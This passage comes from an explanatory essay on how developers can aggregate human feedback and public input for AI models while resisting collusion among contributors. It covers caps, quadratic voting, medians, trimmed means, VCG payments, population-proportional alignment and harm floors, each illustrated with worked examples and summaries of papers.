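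Random selection would make it hard to pack Frazier's council, but it would not make it hard to influence the members once they were chosen. Lobbyists would have two years to approach the 100 members, and experts from government and industry would prepare the members' training materials.

### What open participation offers

A random sample may miss people who know something important. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population has about a 37% chance of being left out of a sample of 1,000. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a rare disease, the patients most likely to notice may never be invited. The low-income students who want a chatbot to mention the Pell Grant could also no longer gain influence by persuading others to take part.

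Dai (2026) argues in *Who is the public?* that the public has important things to say about its experiences with AI, and that decision makers usually don't listen. A survey with prompts chosen in advance is a poor way to learn about problems the developer hasn't thought of. A single sample may also soon be out of date. Many of the teams that OpenAI funded found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next.

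One compromise is to let anyone raise an issue and have a random sample decide it. Under Frazier's similar plan, members of the public could propose a constitution by collecting 100,000 electronic signatures. An organised group could get its proposal considered this way, but the council would still choose. The signatures would need their own identity checks, or one person with enough fake accounts could get a proposal considered.

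AI agents might let more people take part in these decisions. In a study with 746 participants, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested agents that deliberate on people's behalf. Most participants preferred to take part themselves, but they liked the agents better than giving their views to a single AI model. In separate experiments, agents had more influence when instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative. Members of a bloc could gain extra influence by sharing the instructions that worked best, even if every person had exactly one agent.

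## Limiting the weight of each contributor

Even if every contributor is a real person with one account and a secret vote, the aggregation rule determines how much each of them can change the shared model. A developer can cap people's weights, make extra votes increasingly expensive, use a median instead of an average, or charge people for the effect of their reports. These methods restrain someone who acts alone, but groups can get around most of them. Some methods resist collusion much better than others.

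### Caps per person

The simplest cap gives every contributor the same total weight, however many labels they submit. It would reduce the influence of the 20 prolific labellers in the earlier example from about 9% to 2%.

If contributors also report how strongly they feel, the developer has to cap those reports too. Suppose the scale runs up to 1, the 980 honest contributors typically report 0.25, and the other 20 always report 1, which gives those 20 about 7.5% of the total weight. Lowering the maximum to 0.25 would reduce their share to 2%, but people with a lot at stake could then report no stronger feelings than people who care only a little.

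A cap on each person's influence may do little to restrain two people who collude. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, says a rule has bounded individual influence if one person can move the result only within a limited range once everyone else has reported. Picking the second-lowest of 100 numbers satisfies this condition, because if one person reports an absurdly low number, the result is the lowest number anyone else gave. But if two people report −1,000, the result is −1,000.

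### Quadratic pricing

Quadratic voting lets people express strong preferences, but each extra vote on a question costs more than the last. Each person has a budget of credits, and casting v votes on a question costs v² credits. The first vote costs 1 credit, the tenth costs 19, and all ten together cost 100. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) explains that, under one model of rational voting, people reveal how much they care because they buy extra votes only on questions that matter to them.

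Under quadratic voting, one person pays 100 credits to cast ten votes, but ten colluders who cast one vote each pay only 10 credits in total. As *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* points out, secret collusion therefore makes the price of votes linear again.

With fixed budgets, a group gains most from colluding when its members care about different things. If ten people all care only about the same question, each will spend all their credits on it with or without an agreement. Suppose instead that Ann cares only about how a chatbot answers cooking questions and Ben only about tax. With 100 credits each, they can each cast ten votes on their own topic. If they agree to spend 50 credits each on cooking and 50 on tax, each casts about 7.1 votes per topic, and each topic gets about 14.1 votes instead of ten.

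*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) derives this gain, a factor of √2, for a programme in which the blockchain network Optimism rewards past projects. Voters in the programme could not split their tokens among many accounts, so the attack needs no fake identities. By the same arithmetic, 100 people who each favour a different topic could get 100 votes on each topic instead of ten.

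People who disagree can also save credits by colluding. If Ann casts three votes for an answer and Ben casts one against it, the net result is two votes in favour. If they agree that Ann will cast two and Ben none, the result is the same, but Ann spends 4 credits instead of 9 and Ben spends none instead of 1. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) analyses such deals, which leave every total unchanged, make no colluder worse off and benefit at least one. Colluders can spend the credits they save on other questions.

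Ann can do even better by cheating on the cooking and tax bargain. If she spends all her credits on cooking while Ben keeps his side, her topic gets 17.1 votes and his gets 7.1. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) describes a similar temptation in quadratic funding. A secret ballot would help prevent such bargains, because Ben could not check how Ann voted.

It is also unclear how much of this collusion a developer should want to stop. In an example from *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021), two voters increase their joint influence by exaggerating their support for an option they both like. The paper compares this to forming a political party and concludes that voting systems apparently cannot avoid it.

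### Medians

A median doesn't depend on how extreme a report is. Suppose five contributors say how much humour a chatbot should use, and their honest answers are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

| What changes | Reports | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 becomes 10 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 10 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 become 10 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 10, 10 | 0.5 | 4.24 |
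| 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 become 10 | 0.1, 0.2, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 6.06 |

Two liars can move the median to 0.5, but only if they wanted less humour in the first place. Anyone who wants more than 0.3 is already above the median, so exaggerating has no effect. Somebody who wants 0.3 or less has to report a higher number to raise the median, and that person ends up further from what they want. The same is true of lowering the median, so every coalition that moves it by lying includes someone who loses. This illustrates the earlier result about single-peaked preferences, which *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) credits to the economist Hervé Moulin.

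This protection depends on the colluders caring about the result. Someone who wants 0.1 might still report 10 if paid $50, and a saboteur might do it without being paid. Such people can't push the median beyond the range of everyone else's reports if they make up less than half of the pool, but if they make up more than half, as in the last row of the table, they can set it wherever they like.

A tiny bloc can have a lot of power over a median if the rest of the pool is polarised. Suppose 49 people want 0, another 49 want 1, and a bloc of three all report the same number. That number is the median, so 3% of the contributors can choose any result between 0 and 1. If the developer limited reports to that range and took the average, the three could move the result only between about 0.485 and 0.515. But individuals can manipulate an average by exaggerating, which the median prevents.

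A developer can get both kinds of protection by adding fixed "phantom" ballots, which count towards the median but belong to nobody. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) traces the idea to Moulin. With 100 phantoms spaced evenly between 0 and 1, the three people in the polarised pool can again move the result only between 0.485 and 0.515, and still nobody gains by lying, alone or together. But a majority no longer gets its way. If 61 people want 0.1 and 40 want 0.9, the result is about 0.4. I think that is a reasonable trade-off on questions where a compromise makes sense, such as how cautious a chatbot should be.

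Medians can also waste expertise. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) compares the median of workers' feedback with the judgement of the most accurate worker. The median still does worse no matter how long the process runs, even if every worker is honest.

### A median method for RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues designed a method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs to make RLHF approximately strategyproof. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of feature weights that makes a labeller's choices most probable. The method has four steps:

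1. Fit a separate reward function to each labeller's comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights that are still plausible given the limited data.
3. Choose one plausible set of weights per labeller and take the median for each feature separately. Repeat this for every possible combination to get a set of plausible medians.
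4. Find how well each policy would do under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy that does best.

This defeats the lone labeller from earlier who pretended to love bullet points, because the median weight on them would remain zero.

The method's guarantees rely on what Kleine Buening and colleagues call the hyperrectangle assumption. They assume that the combinations of average feature levels that policies can achieve form a box, so the developer can set each feature without affecting the others. This is a strong assumption, since a chatbot that has to keep its answers short can't always add detail without cutting something else.

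If the assumption holds and the developer knows everyone's weights exactly, the best policy sets a feature to its maximum when the median weight is positive and to its minimum when it is negative. The method is then a majority vote on each feature, and no individual can gain by lying. Real labels are noisy, however, and a labeller with a mild preference may exaggerate it so that the method doesn't mistake its direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the most that a labeller can gain by misreporting is

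C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here d is the number of features, k is the number of labellers, n is the number of comparisons from each labeller, and C is a constant. The coverage term κ is large if the labeller's comparisons give little information about some of the policies the method might choose.

The other guarantee limits how far average welfare falls below the best possible level. With the same probability, the loss is at most

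C × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy only. The first part shrinks as more people take part. The second part grows with the number of people, and keeping it steady with ten times as many labellers takes roughly a hundred times as many comparisons from each.

Few labellers provide that much data. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, someone who ranked four answers to each of 20 prompts made the equivalent of 120 pairwise comparisons. With 15 features, √(d/n) is about 0.35, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 150,000 comparisons per person. The constants could make the real bound tighter or looser, but it shrinks slowly as comparisons increase. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their results but report no experiments.

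The welfare guarantee also may not hold when opinions are lopsided, because its proof assumes that the median of many labellers' weights approaches their average. Suppose 60% of labellers put a weight of −0.1 on mentioning the Pell Grant and 40% put a weight of 1 on it. The average is 0.34, so mentioning the grant would increase welfare. But the median is −0.1 however many people take part, so the method leaves it out.

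### Trades between labellers

Neither guarantee covers coalitions, and two people can manipulate the method by trading. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are the only labellers, and the developer estimates everyone's reported weights perfectly. The policy can set humour and detail independently, each to any value between −1 and 1.

| Labeller | True weight on humour | True weight on detail | Benefit if all are honest | Benefit if Ann and Ben trade |
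|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Ben | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Cat | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

If everyone is honest, both medians are −1 and the policy sets both features to their minimum. If Ann and Ben instead each report a weight of 1 on both features, both medians become 1 and the policy sets both features to their maximum. Ann and Ben each gain 4 points, so the method isn't group-strategyproof even with perfect data.

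The trade increases total welfare here, but it would still work if Cat's weights were −5 on each feature. She would then lose 20 points while Ann and Ben gained 8 between them.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes a strategyproof method as one that, in effect, offers each person a menu of possible models and deploys her favourite. The menu depends only on what the others report, so Ann can't add to her own by lying, but Ben can add funny models to it by claiming to like humour. When he is honest, every model on her menu has as little humour as possible.

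### Several features at once

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a person always wants either more or less of a feature. In another common model, each person has a favourite level of every feature and wants the result as close to that level as possible.

When people measure closeness by straight-line distance, taking the median of each feature works well against individuals acting alone. Jia proves that, with at least three contributors, no other deterministic strategyproof rule that treats contributors alike has a better worst case. The total distance between the result and people's favourites is never more than about 1.55 times the minimum possible, however many people or features there are. The 1/k bound is much worse because it applies to people with any preferences at all.

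Groups can still manipulate this median. *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (Tang, Yu and Zhao, 2018) gives an example with five people and three features. Three people each want a level of 1 on a different feature and 0 on the other two. The remaining two people want 1 on every feature, so all three medians are 1. If the first three report 0 on every feature, the medians become 0, and each of them gets the level she wanted on two features instead of one.

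The example measures distance by adding up the differences across features instead of using straight-line distance. Tang and colleagues suggest that with this kind of distance, the median is safe from joint lies when there are only two features. Ann and Ben could still make their trade with two features because each cared three times as much about one as about the other.

For straight-line distance and two or more features, Tang and colleagues prove that any rule that doesn't use chance, respects unanimous wishes and prevents all joint lies must be a dictatorship. With 1,000 contributors, the total distance can then be 999 times the minimum in the worst case, compared with 1.55 times for the median, which prevents individual lies but not all joint ones. Using chance helps little. If the result must also shift by the same amount whenever all reports shift together, the rule can only choose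 points between the favourites of two particular people.

A weaker goal is to prevent lies by a bloc whose members all want the same result. Tang and colleagues propose a rule that uses the average of all reports half the time and a randomly chosen person's report the other half. If one of n contributors moves her report a distance t away from her favourite, she can bring the average closer to her favourite by at most t/n, for an expected gain of at most t/(2n). But the rule might also pick her false report, for an expected loss of t/(2n). The same calculation applies to a bloc with a single favourite, so it can't gain by lying together. A saboteur who doesn't care where the result ends up can still move the average as far as the permitted reports allow.

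### Averaging model updates

In federated learning, the operator combines participants' updates, which are lists of changes to the model's weights. It can cap each participant's influence by shrinking any update whose overall size exceeds a limit. If the limit is 1 and the operator averages 1,000 updates, one participant can move the model by at most 0.001 per round. Twenty colluders pushing in the same direction can move it by 0.02, and they can push again in the next round.

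Another option is a trimmed mean. For each weight in the model, the operator sorts the proposed changes, discards a fixed number from each end and averages the rest. Suppose the operator discards the two highest and two lowest of ten proposals. Eight honest participants propose changes from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, averaging 0.45, and two colluders propose 100. The operator discards both false proposals, along with 0.1 and 0.2, and the other six average 0.55. The colluders have still raised the result, because the operator discarded their proposals instead of 0.7 and 0.8.

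If honest proposals range from 0.1 to 0.7 and three colluders each propose 100, discarding only two proposals from each end leaves one proposal of 100, which raises the average to about 17. The operator therefore has to discard at least as many proposals from each end as there are colluders. Even small shifts can add up across weights. For example, a shift of 0.1 in each of a million weights moves the model by a Euclidean distance of 100.

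Taking the median of each weight across participants' updates tolerates any hostile group smaller than half of the participants. Krum, a rule from 2017, instead keeps the single update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. If f participants are hostile, Krum's guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 participants, so a group of 100 can include at most 48 attackers.

No rule based only on the updates can guarantee protection when half the participants are hostile. If 50 participants send one update and 50 send another, the operator receives the same data whichever side is honest. The guarantees also usually depend on honest updates being similar. A hospital that treats a rare disease may send an unusual but accurate update, and a rule that discards outliers could reject it.

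These methods don't transfer directly to preference labels. A choice between two answers can't be an extreme number, so the developer first has to estimate something about each labeller, as the median method does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* compares defences for human feedback to robust statistics, but the defences it describes include changes to how the developer collects the data as well as how the developer combines it.

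### Payments

The payment rules mentioned earlier, which charge people for the losses their reports impose on others, are Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* notes that they can also treat everyone alike if the value each person places on money simply adds to the value they place on the result.

Suppose answer X is worth $4 each to Ann and Ben, and answer Y is worth $10 to Cat. If everyone is honest, Y wins by $10 to $8, and Cat pays $8, the value Ann and Ben would have received without her. If Ann alone lies and claims that X is worth $11 to her, X wins by $15 to $10. She then pays $6, the difference between Cat's $10 loss and Ben's $4 gain, for an answer worth $4 to her, so lying leaves her $2 worse off than honesty.

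But if Ann and Ben both claim $11, their preferred answer, X, wins by $22 to $10, and neither pays anything because X would still have won with only one of their claims. The total value falls from $10 to $8. One person with two accounts could do the same.

The payment scheme in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* usually withstood large coalitions, but its purpose was to elicit honest ratings, not to choose between competing preferences.

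Park and colleagues have adapted payments to RLHF. Their labellers assign a probability to each candidate answer instead of choosing one, and each wants the pooled probabilities to be close to her own. The method charges labellers so that honesty is each one's best strategy, whatever the others report. This guarantee only covers lies by individuals, and a VCG mechanism also provides it despite being vulnerable to coalitions.

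A secret ballot would also be less effective at breaking up the deal between Ann and Ben than at breaking up vote trades in quadratic voting. If Ben keeps his promise to claim $11, Ann gets X for free whether she claims $11 or tells the truth, so she gains nothing by cheating him.

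## Limiting a bloc to its share of the population

Kim and colleagues propose limiting the influence of groups instead of individuals. If 20% of contributors favour an answer, the aggregation rule keeps that answer's probability below a ceiling that depends on the group's 20% share, however its members fill in their labels.

### Two axioms

In voting theory, an axiom is a condition that a rule must meet for every possible set of preferences. Kim and colleagues group contributors by first choice, so group k is everyone whose favourite is answer k. The group's share of the population is w(k), and the probability that the trained model gives answer k is p(k).

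Their first axiom, population-proportional alignment, sets a minimum for every group:

p(k) / w(k) ≥ α.

If α is 0.5, a group with 20% of the contributors gets its favourite at least 10% of the time. If α is 1, every group gets exactly its share. The value of α may vary with the preferences in the pool but must always be above zero.

The other axiom, population-bounded manipulability, sets a maximum. Suppose the members of group k misreport in any way they like while everyone else's reports stay the same. The new probability p′(k) must satisfy

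p′(k) ≤ γ₁ × w(k) + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

With γ₁ = 1, the group can't raise its favourite's probability above the group's share of the population. Smaller values of γ₁ give a higher ceiling, but only a group that makes up the whole pool can make its favourite certain. Unlike strategyproofness, the axiom lets people gain by lying, up to the ceiling. The ceiling also applies when the group reports honestly, so it limits blocs that have no need to lie.

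RLHF without a drift penalty violates both axioms, because it can give one answer every time. So does Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, three groups make up 42%, 25% and 33% of the pool, and each favours a different answer and splits evenly over the other two. Nash learning always gives the largest group's answer. If the 33% group falsely claims to prefer the smallest group's answer to the largest group's, its own favourite goes from never appearing to appearing half the time. When the three groups are almost equal in size, the same lie makes its favourite nearly certain.

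Random dictatorship satisfies both axioms perfectly, but it needs everyone's first choice, which totals from pairwise comparisons don't always reveal. Suppose one pool contains three people who rank the answers A > B > C, B > A > C and C > A > B. In another pool, two people rank them A > B > C and one ranks them C > B > A. In both pools, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two votes to one, so a method that uses only these totals must treat the pools alike. Random dictatorship would give each answer a third of the time in the first pool, but in the second it would give A two-thirds of the time and never give B.

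### Estimating shares from comparisons

The totals do at least limit how large each group can be. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A to every rival, so A's support in any comparison is at least its group's population share. Kim and colleagues define u(k) as answer k's lowest support against any rival, which means that w(k) can't exceed u(k). Their method has three steps:

1. For each pair of answers, find the fraction of people who prefer each one.
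2. For each answer, take the lowest of its fractions as u(k).
3. Give each answer with probability p(k) = u(k) / (sum of all the u's).

In both three-person pools, u is 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, so the model gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each.

Since u(k) is never less than w(k), every group gets at least its population share divided by the sum of the u's. A developer can calculate that sum from the comparisons before releasing the model, and so knows how strong the guarantee is. With only two answers, the sum is 1 and the result is exactly proportional. In the near-tie of 501 to 499, the model gives the two answers 50.1% and 49.9% of the time, whereas RLHF without a penalty always gives the answer preferred by the 501.

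The guarantee can be weak when there are many answers, and no method that uses only pairwise totals can avoid this. Suppose people split evenly on every pair of 20 answers. Under any such method, at least one answer appears no more than 5% of the time. That answer could be the favourite of half the pool and the last choice of the other half, since this would also produce an even split in each of its comparisons. The half who favour it would then get at most a tenth of their share. For M answers, the highest α that such a method could guarantee in every case is 2/M.

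### How far a lie can go

A group that wants its favourite to appear more often has no reason to rank it below first, because that could only lower its support. What the group can do is rank strong rivals falsely low. But each rival keeps the support of the people who rank it first, and those people make up the remaining 1 − w of the pool. The rivals' u's therefore always add up to at least 1 − w, and the group's favourite can't exceed

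u / (u + 1 − w) ≤ (w + 1) / 2.

The right-hand side is the ceiling the axiom requires, with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1/2. For a group with w = 0.2 and u = 0.3, the first expression gives 0.3/1.1, or about 0.27, while the general ceiling is 0.6. The table compares the two in other cases.

| Population share w | Lowest pairwise support u | u / (u + 1 − w) | (w + 1) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
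| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.725 |

The general ceiling is never below one half, so it barely constrains small groups, and the more specific limit is much more useful for them. If everyone outside a group prefers the same rival to the group's favourite answer, u equals w and the group can't make its favourite appear more often than its share of the population. A group of 2% can make its favourite appear 29% of the time only if that answer has at least 40% support against every rival, and most of that support must come from outside the group. The specific limit also implies that when w and u are both at most one half, lying can't make the answer appear more than half the time.

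In the earlier example with 100 evaluators, where 11 of B's 45 supporters falsely ranked A last, the lie now has no effect. A's lowest support is the 55% it gets against B. The lie reduces A's support against C from 100% to 89%, which is still above 55%, and C's lowest support stays at zero because everyone still prefers B to C. The probabilities therefore stay at 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. They would stay the same even if all 45 lied, whereas under ordinary RLHF with a drift penalty, that lie cut A's probability from 88% to 0.5%.

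Lying can still help the liars in other pools. To show that RLHF can be manipulated, Kim and colleagues use a pool in which 30% of people rank the answers A > B > C, 45% rank them B > A > C, and 25% rank them C > A > B. If B's supporters falsely rank A last, RLHF without a penalty switches from always giving A to always giving B. The new method gives these results for the same lie.

| Answer | Population share | Everyone honest | B's supporters rank A last |
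|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 44% | 30% |
| B | 45% | 36% | 45% |
| C | 25% | 20% | 25% |

When everyone is honest, A gets more than its share because the other two groups both rank it second. The lie hides some of that support and raises B by nine percentage points, exactly to its population share. But A falls by 14 points, so any liar who likes A nearly as much as B is worse off. The axioms don't reflect this loss because they depend only on how often each group gets its first choice.

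### The conflict with majority rule

A rule that limits every group to roughly its share can't always choose the majority's favourite. Kim and colleagues prove this with only two answers. If 60% of people prefer answer 1, a Condorcet-consistent rule must always give answer 1, so the other 40% never get theirs. This violates population-proportional alignment for any α above zero.

A developer can balance the two goals by making each probability proportional to u × exp(βu) instead of u. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the drift penalty. At β = 0 the method is the same as before. As β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the answer with the highest u, which is the answer that beats every rival head to head if there is one. The next table applies the formula to two questions with two answers each.

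| β | Majority's answer, 55 to 45 split | Minority's answer, 97 to 3 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 3% |
| 1 | 57% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 77% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 99.996% | practically never |

Raising β brings back some of the sensitivity that makes RLHF attractive to a bloc, and the proof of the manipulation ceiling covers only β = 0. Small groups also lose their influence at much lower values of β than large ones. At β = 10, the 45% group still gets its answer almost a quarter of the time, but the 3% group almost never does.

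### Tests on film rankings and a language model

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. In each of 50 trials, they drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons from the rankings and fitted RLHF, Nash learning and their own method. They then measured how much a single group could raise the probability of its favourite film by misreporting.

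Manipulation gained an average of 0.0611 under RLHF, 0.0124 under Nash learning and 0.00089 under the new method at β = 1, which is about one-seventieth of the RLHF gain. The new method did better than both alternatives for values of β up to 10. RLHF here always recommends a single film, so a lie either changes the recommendation completely or does nothing. Its average gain of six percentage points probably reflects a few lies that changed the recommendation and many that did nothing.

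This resistance to manipulation comes with a lower win rate, which Kim and colleagues measured as how often people would prefer a method's recommendation to a film picked at random. The win rate was 77.8% for RLHF, 77.1% for Nash learning and 59.9% for the new method at β = 0. Raising β eventually brought the new method up to RLHF's figure, but by then its proportionality had fallen from 0.49 to zero. Proportionality here is the lowest ratio of probability to population share for any group, and at β = 0 it was well above the 0.26 that the formula guarantees for this pool.

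Comparing win rates favours RLHF by construction. An answer's chance of beating a random rival is its Borda count, rescaled, so a method that picks the Borda winner must score highest. The 18-point gap measures how much average approval a developer gives up for proportionality, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the RLHF system if they also cared about being represented.

The second set of tests used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. A language model has too many possible answers to compare them all, so Kim and colleagues trained a network to find, for each answer, the other answer that does best against it. They used this network to estimate u, then trained the language model to match the resulting probabilities. They say the method takes about as much computing as RLHF and more than DPO, which they used as the baseline.

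In one test, 1,000 simulated evaluators ranked ten colours as answers to questions such as "What is your favorite color?" The other two tests, on expertise and style, used 52,000 instructions and two simulated groups that made up 80% and 20% of the population. In the expertise test, one group wanted answers suited to a schoolchild and the other wanted answers suited to a PhD student. In the style test, one wanted friendly answers and the other unfriendly ones. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers for each group and later judged which group the trained model's answers suited. The win rates below compare the trained model with the original model.

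| Test | Measure | β = 0 | β = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Win rate | 61.6% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| Colours | Proportionality | 0.088 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Expertise | Win rate | 76.1% | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| Expertise | Proportionality | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style | Win rate | 84.0% | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| Style | Proportionality | 0.501 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

At β = 0, the new method was more proportional than DPO in all three tests. None of the tests measured manipulation, so the evidence that the method limits lying comes from the film rankings and the proof. The simulated evaluators' disagreements were also tidier than those of real contributors.

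The trained models were much less proportional than the theory predicts. With two kinds of answer, the formula gives a proportionality of 1 at β = 0, but the measured values were 0.14 and 0.50. Kim and colleagues say noise in GPT-4.1's judgements obscured the effect of β in these two tests. Such noise can't explain the results of the colour test, where they calculated the probabilities directly from the model. There, raising β from 0 to 0.0001, which should change almost nothing, cut proportionality from 0.088 to 0.024. Something in the training seems to matter more than the formula. At β = 1, the setting with the very low manipulation figure for films, the language model was slightly less proportional than DPO on both expertise and style. Kim and colleagues describe the results as initial evidence that the method can scale.

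### Blocs with more than one favourite

The specific limit on lying assumes that the members of one group share a first choice and misreport while everyone else's reports stay the same. Real blocs may unite people with different favourites against a common rival. Suppose 40% of people favour A, 30% favour B and 30% favour C. B's and C's supporters all rank A second, while half of A's supporters rank B second and half rank C second.

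| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population share | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone honest | 53.8% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Only B's supporters rank A last | 33.3% | 25.0% | 41.7% |
| B's and C's supporters both rank A last | 28.6% | 35.7% | 35.7% |

The formula limits B to 30% when B's supporters act alone, and in this pool they can reach only 25%. An agreement with C's supporters raises B and C to 35.7% each and pushes A well below its population share. Kim and colleagues also show that the general ceiling of (w + 1)/2 still holds when every group misreports at once, but here that ceiling is 65%, which is too high to prevent the agreement.

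The agreement is fragile, like the vote trades described earlier. If B's supporters keep their promise but C's supporters report honestly, C appears 41.7% of the time instead of 35.7%.

### Extra accounts and duplicate answers

A limit based on population share is only as reliable as the count of contributors. If 200 of 1,000 contributors favour an answer and someone adds 200 fake accounts that agree with them, their apparent share rises from 20% to 33%, and the limit on their influence rises with it. People who label many examples can also inflate their bloc's share unless the developer gives every contributor equal total weight.

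Near-identical answers can inflate a group's influence even if every account is real. Suppose 55 people prefer A and 45 prefer B, and the developer then adds a second version of B with slightly different wording. Nobody's preference between A and B changes, and people split evenly between the two versions of B. Each version has 45% support against A and 50% against the other, so both have a u of 0.45. A's probability falls from 55% to 0.55/1.45, or 38%, and the combined probability of the two versions of B rises to 62%, so the minority gets its way most of the time without anyone lying.

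The proof still holds, because it counts the supporters of each version as a separate group. But a chatbot can phrase the same advice in thousands of ways, so the problem could be serious in practice. It would be worst if contributors could submit their own candidate answers. A developer could merge similar answers before calculating the probabilities, but would then have to decide which differences in wording matter.

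### Giving extreme groups a share

Proportionality also means that the model will sometimes express views that a developer might not want it to express. If 3% of contributors want a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose of a drug and the choice is between two answers, the method at β = 0 gives the dangerous answer 3% of the time. If a million people asked such a question, about 30,000 would get the dangerous answer, whereas none would under majority rule.

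Raising β would nearly eliminate the dangerous answer, but it would do the same to any other answer with 3% support, including information about the Pell Grant if the low-income students who want it are also 3% of the pool. The formula depends only on how many people prefer an answer, not on the answer's effects. A developer could instead remove dangerous answers before the vote and apply proportionality to the rest. That seems sensible for drug doses, but it leaves the developer to decide which views count as extreme.

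### Limiting harm instead of influence

Another approach is to limit how badly the result may treat anyone, whatever their numbers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proposes choosing the model with the highest total benefit, subject to a floor for each person:

U(n) ≥ b(n) for every person n.

As before, U(n) is how much better person n does with the model than with a coin toss on every query. The floor b(n) could be zero, so that nobody does worse than with a coin toss. It could also be the benefit the person would get under random dictatorship, or it could allow a loss of up to a fixed fraction of the most they could have gained. A floor of zero is always achievable, since a model that tosses coins gives everyone a benefit of zero. This floor also protects every group, because a group's benefit is an average of its members' benefits.

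Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the best model under these floors is the one that maximises a weighted total, with extra weight given only to people who would otherwise fall below their floor. This could protect the low-income students without requiring them to organise, provided the developer knows how much the Pell Grant matters to them.

The researchers tested floors on the chatbot dataset mentioned earlier. Maximising total benefit, ordinary RLHF and random dictatorship each left some of the 2,387 people worse off than a coin toss would. The floors prevented this but lowered the average benefit, and higher floors lowered it further. The loss came from a small number of people whose floors forced the model to change, and including them made everyone else worse off.

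That gives a contributor a reason to exaggerate how badly the model treats her. Suppose two queries come up equally often, and 99 people prefer the first answer to each by 1 point. Ann prefers the second answer to query 1 by 1 point and the first answer to query 2 by 2 points. If she is honest, the model gives the first answer to both queries, and her benefit is 0.25, which is above a floor of zero.

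If Ann claims to care only about query 1, the model appears to harm her, and the floor forces it to toss a coin on that query. Her true benefit rises from 0.25 to 0.5, while the benefit to each of the other 99 people falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a total loss of almost 25 points. A floor of zero therefore protects people from the majority but lets a single liar block an answer that nearly everyone wants.

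A looser constraint, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call public spirit, allows a person to lose something if the average gain is large enough. A change is allowed if (1 − γ) times each person's loss is no more than γ times the average gain, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, no one may lose anything. On a single query where 99 people gain 0.5 each and one person loses 0.5, the average gain is 0.49, so any γ above about 0.51 allows the majority's answer. The constraint makes Ann's lie less effective, but it also weakens the protection for people whose losses are real.

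An earlier version of the paper includes both the floor, which limits the harm done to each person, and a limit on the harm each person can cause. Under the second limit, accommodating any one person must not reduce the average benefit of the rest by more than a set amount. Ann's lie would break a strict version of this rule if the developer compared the result with the model that 99 people want. But no model could then satisfy both this rule and the floor Ann claims, so the developer would have to decide whether to believe her.

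This constraint also applies to one person at a time. If 20 people coordinate their lies, "everyone else" for each of them includes the other 19, whose gains help hide the harm to outsiders. The developer could apply the limit to the 20 as a group, but only after identifying its members.

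## Discounting agreement among connected contributors

A developer that knows which contributors are connected can give their agreement less weight than the same agreement among strangers. This is called a correlation discount, and it can also apply to people who usually act alike. The main versions were designed for quadratic funding, the method of matching donations described earlier, and most of the practical evidence comes from the fundraising platform Gitcoin.

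### Quadratic funding, pair by pair

Quadratic funding pays a project the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts, so 100 gifts of $1 yield $10,000, of which a sponsor adds $9,900. Expanding the square shows that the sponsor adds √(a × b) for every ordered pair of donors who gave a and b. Ann with Ben and Ben with Ann count separately, so 100 donors form 9,900 pairs, and the sponsor adds $1 for each. The subsidy therefore rewards agreement between two people, and a designer can reduce it for pairs who would probably have agreed anyway.

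The formula funds a project by the right amount if donors care only about themselves. Each donor keeps giving until another dollar would cost her more than she gains from it. When everyone has stopped, the last dollar of funding is worth exactly a dollar to all the donors together, which is efficient. Miller and colleagues (2025) prove that the formula pays too much if donors also care about one another. For example, if concern for friends doubles every donor's estimate of the benefit, the last dollar produces only 50 cents of real benefit.

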